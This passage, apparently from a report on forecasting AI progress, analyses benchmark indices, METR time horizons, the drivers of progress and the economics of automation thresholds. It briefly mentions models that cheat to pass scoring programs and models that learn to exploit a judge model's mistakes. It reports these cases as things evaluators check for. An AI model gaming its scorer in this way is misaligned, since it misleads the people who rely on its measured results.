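The result also depends on which benchmarks and systems are included. Developers mostly build tests that a computer can score and that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so the task can't weaken the common factor, however important it is. Almost all the systems in the table are general language models, and adding chess engines and warehouse robots would make the correlations much weaker. A factor that explains 80% of the variance therefore describes how one family of systems varies on the tests people chose for it. It does not mean that AI can do 80% of any set of tasks, or that a model's other abilities will improve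 along with its score.

### Indices and profiles

Epoch's Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they never took the same tests. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*σ*(*α*(*b*) × [*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*)]),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *α* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 would score 27%, and one with a capability of 150 would score 73%. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so a chain of overlapping tests can connect models from different years. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only the differences mean anything.

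*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this "benchmark stitching" as a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities. It solves the problem that most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. However, the index assumes that one dimension is enough and can't be used to test that assumption. It also doesn't indicate what score a job requires. In the trial that Hong reported, the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 both missed Epoch's own standard for employees.

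In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for the demands a question makes, covering abilities such as reasoning and different kinds of knowledge. They had a language model use the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A question might rate high on specialist knowledge but very low on reasoning. They then tested 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each model a profile of abilities, in units that could in principle also be used for people.

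This approach works at the level of individual questions, so it can predict which ones within a task a model will get wrong. The predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. The ratings also exposed problems with the benchmarks. One test of logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge, so a low score could reflect a weakness in either. A test of reasoning about time contained only questions of medium difficulty, so it could not measure very weak or very strong models. The method still depends on how well its 18 scales cover the demands of real work, and all the questions came from existing benchmarks.

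*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives each of its ten domains 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system that scored 5.7 out of 10 in every domain would have the same total but be useful for quite different things. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide a weakness by using a strength to compensate for it, for example by giving a model a very long text to work from because it can't store long-term memories.

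The equal weights are a convention, since nothing in the data shows that hearing and mathematics matter equally. A progress model can use the ten separate scores instead of the total, but it then needs a set of weights for each task, which neither psychology nor the benchmarks provide.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The original 2025 version combined three sets of tasks because no single set was both easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for a current one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that one set consisted of 66 small steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds.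 Another set contained much harder research problems, on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used before November 2026. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated to pass the scoring program.

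METR next fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, the curve can be written as

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80% and the left-hand side equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

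Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Halving the longer figure about 3.4 times gives the shorter one, so *β* is about 0.41, and each doubling in length reduces the odds of success by a third. These two points determine the rest of the curve:

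| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve falls slowly, so a single horizon gives little idea of how a model does on shorter or longer work. The curve also averages over tasks of the same length that differ greatly in difficulty for the AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its performance was therefore jagged even within a single field, and a user who knows which third a task belongs to can predict the result much better than from the curve alone.

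METR measures an AI's horizon by how long tasks take people who are new to the project. A long-standing member of staff might finish a five-hour task much sooner. AI agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for five hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is an arbitrary and low threshold, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. He is right that few employers would accept a 50% success rate, but it is more defensible as a way of tracking progress. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty ones could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But the two do not always rise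 together. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

### What doubling every 3.6 months means

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, after *m* months it is

*H*(*m*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 12/3.6 = 3.33 times a year, so it grows roughly tenfold (2^3.33 ≈ 10). In its original paper, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, which is only a 3.3-fold rise in a year.

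Small errors in the doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

### A test that became too easy

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months earlier, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact.

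METR had already enlarged its task suite in January. When it announced the change, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). It also acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, so the suite is a selected sample, like other benchmarks. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

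As failures became rarer, choices in the statistical analysis mattered more. METR (2026) reported in March that it had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that stops fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

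Some readers took the Mythos result as a sign of sudden acceleration. Marcus pointed out that the same model was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index, which covers more than software. Both results can be right, because a model may improve faster at software than at other things. A horizon based on software will then rise faster than a broader index.

There was also evidence that the suite underestimated what models could do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in early 2026, a METR staff member describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take one person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the specifications were unusually exact, but the agents did better than a literal reading of their time horizons would have suggested. The staff member expected METR to struggle to make software tasks hard enough for the models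 due later that year.

### METR's November 2026 results

METR published a new suite of tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers the work involved in developing AI, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones.

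*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Forecasters should not treat the working week as exactly 40 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are estimates, so errors in those estimates matter. Still, the old suite could not have supported a figure this large, so the new one has removed that ceiling for now. At this doubling rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, so a suite adequate for a one-week horizon would need tasks of about ten weeks a year later.

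METR also tested judgement, and the models did much worse. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI's gains to be gradual, called the more creative tests a welcome change and was not surprised by the results. Training works best where a program can check the answer, so a gap of this kind is plausible, but two tests are limited evidence about judgement in general.

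These results are strong evidence against using one time horizon for all of AI research. Designing a useful evaluation may take a METR researcher less than a week, yet models that complete week-long programming tasks failed at it. If a model never succeeds, the curve has no 50% point, and METR can only conclude that the horizon is below the length of the tasks it tried. The pass mark also makes progress hard to see, because models might move from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones while still scoring zero. Brundage recommended measuring degrees of progress for this reason, and the philosophy test comes closer to doing so because a model's ratings can improve gradually.

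METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In earlier work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizon lengths. A modeller can therefore give each field its own horizon and doubling time to produce a capability profile measured in hours.

### The human baselines

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart shows almost nothing of substance, in part because its data on how long tasks take humans comes from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is unusual, since most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average.

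However, errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how large these effects are. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts, which suggest that a task is harder than the successful times imply. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. An error in task length as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

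This answers Witkin well on the rate of progress, except that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Correcting for this would raise the horizons of recent models most and shorten the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR. The November suite does not solve the problem, because longer tasks take more work to time, and three attempts at a 40-hour task need 120 hours of skilled work.

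### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's other main criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's original paper listed several ways they differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. The November suite partly answers this criticism because it has more open-ended tasks and uses researchers' opinions in at least one test. Those results appear alongside the week-long horizon, but the horizon itself still describes performance on cleaner work.

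Internal records from AI companies show how large the difference may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the midpoint of each range gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, but in October it was still only about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week.

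In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He finds that horizons inferred from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's imply. He argues that the gap is growing and concludes that the charts are badly misleading about current abilities and their future growth.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different people. OpenAI's estimates concern work by its own researchers, who know the code and the project's purpose, while METR times newcomers. In a small comparison in METR's original paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that METR would call a week long might therefore take an insider only a day. This could explain much of the difference in level even if METR's measurements are accurate, but it would not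 explain a gap that keeps widening.

Forecasters should use horizons that match the work and the workers in question. Even within the OpenAI average, success rates vary widely: agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company deciding which of its researchers' tasks to hand over first would learn more from those three percentages than from the average.

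## What drives progress in each ability

Some causes of AI progress, such as cheaper chips, affect everything a general model does, from maths to translation. Others, such as the supply of training data, differ from field to field, so some abilities grow faster than others.

### Hardware, research, data and human help

Brundage wanted progress models to include hardware as a separate variable, and he described four ways it interacts with software. Faster hardware can improve the results of an unchanged algorithm, because developers can train a larger neural network on more data in a reasonable time. Better software can make more hardware usable by splitting the work among many machines running in parallel. Improvements in either can make a system complete a task faster without improving the quality of its results. Finally, faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, so they find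 better algorithms sooner. A forecaster who projects hardware and software separately would therefore miss that a chip shortage would slow software progress too.

Research effort matters as well. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combine it with computing power in a standard economic formula:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *Y* is the output of AI research, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people in relevant jobs and *A* is a productivity factor. Research organisations spend about 80% of their value added on staff, and the exponents come from that share rather than from a fit to data on past AI progress. Doubling the computing power raises output by 15%, and doubling the workforce raises it by 74%. Computing power doubled about every two years, so a fixed workforce would double its output in ten years.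 AI papers and patents grew at roughly that rate, but benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, possibly because AI's share of all computing was rising. The formula therefore seems to fit the volume of research better than the abilities of the resulting systems.

Brundage also pointed out that there may be much more training data for some kinds of work than for others. For instance, text is plentiful, but recordings of robots handling household objects are scarce.

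The last driver on his list is the human help a system needs each time someone uses it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google DeepMind's systems, which then needed days of computing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later the company's Gemini Deep Think model worked from the ordinary text within the human time limit. The score rose by only seven points, but users no longer needed experts to translate the problems.

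For these reasons Brundage preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural. The best available performance depends on whether the user has an ordinary computer or the world's largest cluster, how much data exists for the task, and how much expert tuning the user can afford. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so a result that cost $100 would cost $1 to $4 two years later. A forecast for a small firm may therefore need a different starting point from a forecast for an AI company, even for the same task.

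### Growth in compute and efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year and AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 1.49-fold, which together give roughly 5.2-fold growth. Training runs have also lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Annual growth in computing power would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

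Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far less certain. Researchers usually measure it as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach the same capability:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.
- Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
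- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only how cheaply later models reach levels that earlier ones had already reached.

Forecasters often multiply efficiency by computing power to get "effective compute". Under Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold.

Multiplying the two may also count some progress twice. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of the past decade on small models. These innovations could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at that scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The missing gains seem to appear only in larger models. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design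 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Using more computing power increases this advantage without any new invention.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two such innovations, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Efficiency keeps improving as Transformers get larger when it is measured against an LSTM, but there may be no progress over the same period when it is measured against a Transformer. The evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, while the estimate extends to 10²³. The experiments also left out most improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress.

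Growth in computing power and chip performance applies to every ability of a general model, but efficiency gains apply only to some. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much initial training to answer difficult science questions as well as o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning training brought almost no improvement on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. A modeller can therefore use one growth rate for computing power but needs a separate estimate of efficiency for each field.

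### Why AI improves faster at work a computer can check

Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, the attempts are scored, and training adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. If a program can do the scoring, as with numerical answers or code, developers can repeat this millions of times at little cost. For a business strategy or a short story, they need human judges, who are slow and expensive, or another model, whose mistakes the model being trained may learn to exploit.

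Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted later ones, to test whether progress had sped up. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures are based heavily on maths and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

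Automatic checking is not enough by itself to speed up progress. The fourth measure, WeirdML, also scores working code automatically, yet progress on it showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. The earlier data also covered only about a year, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. Reasoning also helps outside maths and code, since only about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's 2025 comparison showed no improvement from it. But most benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers, so the comparison probably overstates how widely the gains apply.

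Models also improve more slowly when they can't write out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) found that time horizons under this restriction doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's usual tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, which may explain part of the gap.

### Growth rates in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the broadest comparison, with horizons estimated from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons doubled every two to six months in software, competition maths and science questions, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and maths but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which would take nearly two years at four months per doubling. That lag stays constant as long as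 the rates are equal, whereas self-driving falls further behind every year.

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, people tend to build benchmarks for things AI is about to get better at, and METR notes that benchmarks largely omit the main skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

Progress looks slower when workers judge the results. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, or every 3.2 to 4.5 years if the work had to be of superior quality. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's, which track time horizons instead of failure rates. A forecasting model could use either measure, as long as it doesn't mix them.

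Progress in robotics went from slow to extremely fast in 2026. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) found that the scores of record-setting models doubled every 54 days between July and October. Scores on the same test can double only about once more, because the best models already averaged 45–48%. The scores also include partial credit, and few attempts completed the whole task.

*RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), a November test of simulated robot tasks, shows how uneven the jump was. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 86% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 77%. Two other OpenAI models succeeded about half the time, and none of the remaining seven exceeded 10%. Tasks with several stages exaggerate such differences. A model that completes each stage of a five-stage task 97% of the time finishes the whole task in 86% of attempts, but a model that completes each stage 63% of the time finishes it in only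 10%.

Epoch AI's separate indices for maths and software engineering can't show which ability is growing faster. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering, according to Epoch's *AI software progress*. But Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each index to match the general one, which removes any difference in their overall rates of growth.

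### A job that needs two abilities

Suppose a job requires abilities A and B, both at 64 times today's level. A doubles every 4 months and B every 12 months. Since 64 is 2⁶, each needs six doublings, which take two years for A and six years for B. AI needs both abilities to do the job, so it can't do it for six years.

A forecaster with a single index would expect it much sooner. A doubles three times a year and B once, an average of two, so the index completes its six doublings in three years. A is then at 512 times today's level and B at only 8. Their geometric mean is 64, so the index describes the average correctly, but B is still at one-eighth of the level the job requires. An arithmetic average would be worse, because A would dominate it and the index would reach 64 after only 2.3 years.

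When a job needs several abilities, the waiting time is the largest value of *d* × log₂(*n*) among them, where *d* is an ability's doubling time and *n* is how many times better it has to become. An ability that improves slowly doesn't always delay the job. If B needed to improve only fourfold, it would be ready after two years, at the same time as A.

Growth rates may also change once people notice which ability AI still lacks for a job. If developers moved their effort to B after two years and halved its doubling time to six months, its remaining four doublings would take two more years, and B would reach the level the job requires after four years instead of six.

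### Abilities that help one another

The example assumes that progress in A does nothing for B. The model of human intelligence that Brundage suggested borrowing can represent such effects. Han van der Maas and colleagues published it in 2006, and its mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the equation as

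d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ,

where the sum covers every ability *j* other than *i*. The level of ability *i* is *x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. The coupling *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, or hinders it if the number is negative. The first term produces an S-shaped curve that levels off at *K*ᵢ, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

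*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

In people, the limits on each ability depend on genes and environment. A modeller of AI could instead assume they rise with computing power, data and better algorithms.

Suppose 16 abilities have the same coupling *c* between every pair, and their limits vary independently across AI systems. Solving the equations for the final levels gives the following results.

| Coupling *c* | Correlation between two abilities across systems | Gain in each other ability when training raises one by 1 point |
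|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Without coupling, a forecaster needs 16 separate projections. At a coupling strength of 0.06, a single index captures most of the differences between systems. Above about 0.067, the abilities raise one another without limit and the model breaks down. At 0.05, scores on different abilities correlate quite strongly, but training one ability raises each of the others by only a sixth as much. A general factor in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that training in maths will improve other work. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that equal coupling produces the same pattern of scores as a single underlying ability, so a forecaster can't distinguish the two from scores alone.

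Coupling also changes the forecast for the two-ability job. Suppose the limits of A and B start out equal, A's limit doubles every 4 months and B's every 12, and each ability keeps pace with its limit. A coupling of 0.01 cuts the wait from 6 years to 4.1, and a coupling of 0.1 cuts it to 3.1, close to the single index's forecast. A grows so fast that even a small fraction of it soon exceeds B's own progress. But this assumes that A's help to B stays proportional to A, however far ahead A gets. If progress in A gave B only one extra doubling, the wait would still be five years.

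### Evidence on transfer between abilities

In people, the measured effects are small. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested adolescents and young adults twice. Vocabulary at the first test accounted for 4.1% of the variation in reasoning gains, and reasoning accounted for 2.1% of the variation in vocabulary gains. Small effects are compatible with the model, in which weak coupling is enough to produce a general factor.

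With AI, researchers can measure coupling more directly by training a model in one field and testing it in another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small language model on algorithmic puzzles improved its algebra by 29.1% and its geometry by 22.3%. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training on code improved maths by 15.4%, even more than it improved code. But models trained on maths, code or both got 0.27% worse on average in fields that depend on specialist knowledge. Training in those fields did help with maths, so coupling can be strong in one direction and absent in the other.

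Training a model on maths can make it better or worse at coding. *Breaking Barriers* found that maths training improved coding, whereas *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. The effect seems to depend on the model and the training data, so a modeller can't simply take one number for it from either paper.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers a plausible reason why training in one field helps some fields more than others. Maths, code and science improved after training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when models were trained on them directly. Maths, code and science are common in the text models first learn from, so later training may bring out knowledge the model already has. If so, transfer should behave more like the single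 extra doubling than like a benefit that keeps growing. These experiments date from mid-2025 and mostly measure one round of training in one field, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a company trains a frontier model in many fields for years.

*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the jump in robotics was a large case of transfer, though it looks like one. GPT-5.6 Sol could already control a robot to some extent, and the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B succeeded where larger, earlier Qwen models failed, but GLM-5.3 Flash, also recent, never succeeded. The paper suggests that differences in training data matter more than size. If developers had added data that happened to suit robots, the jump would be evidence of progress in robotics itself, and a forecaster should not expect the next improvement in language or maths to bring another jump.

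## When a capability is good enough to take over a task

As Brundage warned, rare failures can make an AI system unusable even if it beats people in almost every instance of a task. A high test score therefore isn't enough to decide whether a company should hand the task over. The system also has to reach the automation threshold, the point at which using it becomes worthwhile. This threshold can change a lot even when the AI stays the same, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately from the AI's abilities.

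### A $60 job

Suppose a person does a job for $60. An AI system attempts it for $2, and somebody spends $10 worth of time checking the result. If the check finds an error, the person does the job after all, for another $60. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of using it is

2 + 10 + (1 − *p*) × 60.

This is less than $60 once *p* exceeds 20%. Even a system that fails three times out of four is worth trying, because each failure costs only $12 more than giving the job to the person in the first place.

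The low threshold depends on the check catching every error. If one error in ten escapes and costs $5,000, the average failure costs 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5,000 = $554, and the threshold rises to about 91%. In general, using AI pays when

*p* > 1 − (*h* − *a* − *c*) / [(1 − *m*)*h* + *mL*].

Here *h* is the cost of the person, *a* the cost of the AI's attempt and *c* the cost of the check. The check misses a share *m* of the errors, and each missed error costs *L*.

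In this example, the threshold depends far more on missed errors than on the price of AI. Making the AI free would lower the threshold by less than half a percentage point, while halving the share of errors that go unnoticed would lower it to 84%.

The company can also choose how carefully to check. Suppose a thorough check costs $30 and misses only 1% of errors.

| Check | Cost of check | Errors missed | AI pays above | Average cost per job at 99% success |
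|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100% | 98.8% | $52.00 |
| Quick | $10 | 10% | 91.3% | $17.54 |
| Thorough | $30 | 1% | 74.4% | $33.09 |

With the thorough check, the company can start using AI at a success rate of 74%. Above about 95.5% the quick check becomes cheaper, and above about 99.8% not checking is cheapest. Between 74% and 99.8%, AI attempts every job but a person still spends time on each one. A forecast that gives a single date for automating this job would leave out this period.

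People make expensive mistakes too. If 1% of the person's jobs contain an uncaught $5,000 error, a human job costs $110 on average once errors are included. The threshold with the quick check then falls from 91% to 84%. A machine should be compared with the people who do the work now, although customers and courts may be less forgiving of its mistakes.

### Fitting the system in and getting people to accept it

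The $60 example leaves out the cost of connecting AI to a company's records, equipment and routines. If that costs $100,000 and the company saves $42.46 on each job, it needs about 2,400 jobs to recover the cost.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* uses a small bakery to show why automating a task may not be worth the cost. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time inspecting ingredients. A camera system to do all the inspecting would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more loaves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found few computer-vision tasks worth automating, mainly because single firms are usually too small to recover the cost. By their estimate, even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. But if suppliers sold one system to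 a whole industry, up to 88% of that work, measured by pay, could be worth automating.

Those estimates date from 2024 and assume somebody has to customise a vision system for each use. A general model that can inspect a photograph by following written instructions needs less customisation, so the scale required has probably fallen. The bakery would still have to install cameras and decide what to do when the system rejects a sack of flour.

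Brookings also reports that costs had to fall exponentially to produce a linear increase in the share of work worth automating. Tasks differ so much in wages and scale that they become worth automating at very different prices. Cheaper AI is therefore more likely to cause sudden automation among similar tasks than across the economy.

The same calculation can account for whether people accept AI work. If customers will pay $20 less for work done by AI, the 91% threshold rises to 95%. If the law requires a licensed professional to spend $50 worth of time reviewing each result, and the review still misses one error in ten, the threshold rises to 98.6%. Brundage distinguished between the minimum performance that people will accept from a machine and a superhuman level that would make them prefer one. If AI reaches the second level, customers may pay extra for it, which lowers the threshold.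 Comparing AI with the average worker does not establish either level.

### Users who cannot see where AI is reliable

So far the company has known its success rate. In practice a user may know only how well a system does on average, while its reliability on the task at hand could be much better or worse. Gans treats this lack of information as the main obstacle to adoption. In his model, using AI for a task *x* is worth

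1 − *σ*²(*x*) / *q*,

and not using it is worth zero. Here *σ*²(*x*) is the expected squared error from the earlier example of gaps in the AI's knowledge. The number *q* is high when errors do little harm or are easy to check.

The error averages *X*/6 across a gap of length *X*. With *q* set to 1, the AI is therefore worth using, on average, in gaps of up to 6 metres. In the earlier example, with gaps of 2 and 8 metres, the average gap around a task is 6.8 metres, which is above this limit even though the average gap is only 5 metres. A user who can't tell the gaps apart can expect 1 − 6.8/6 = −0.13 from each task and is right not to use the AI. With the same AI, a user who can tell them apart uses it only in the short gaps and gains 0.2 × (1 − 2/6) = 0.13 per task.

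If every gap shrinks by half, both users gain 0.43 per task, because the AI is worth using everywhere. So information about reliability is most valuable while a system is too unreliable to use blindly. Gans concludes that better models and better information reinforce each other until a system is reliable enough to use blindly, after which they become substitutes.

Users can learn from experience where a system works, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. Someone who has given up on using AI for a kind of task may not notice when a new model can do it. Use could then lag well behind ability even without integration costs.

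The model is less helpful for Brundage's original problem. It depends only on the average squared error, so two systems with the same average count as equally good even if one occasionally fails disastrously. A modeller would have to add the cost of those failures, as in the $60 example.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI contributes to the economy. In their model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the results falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long they must wait to see whether a decision was right. They divide work into four zones:

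| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

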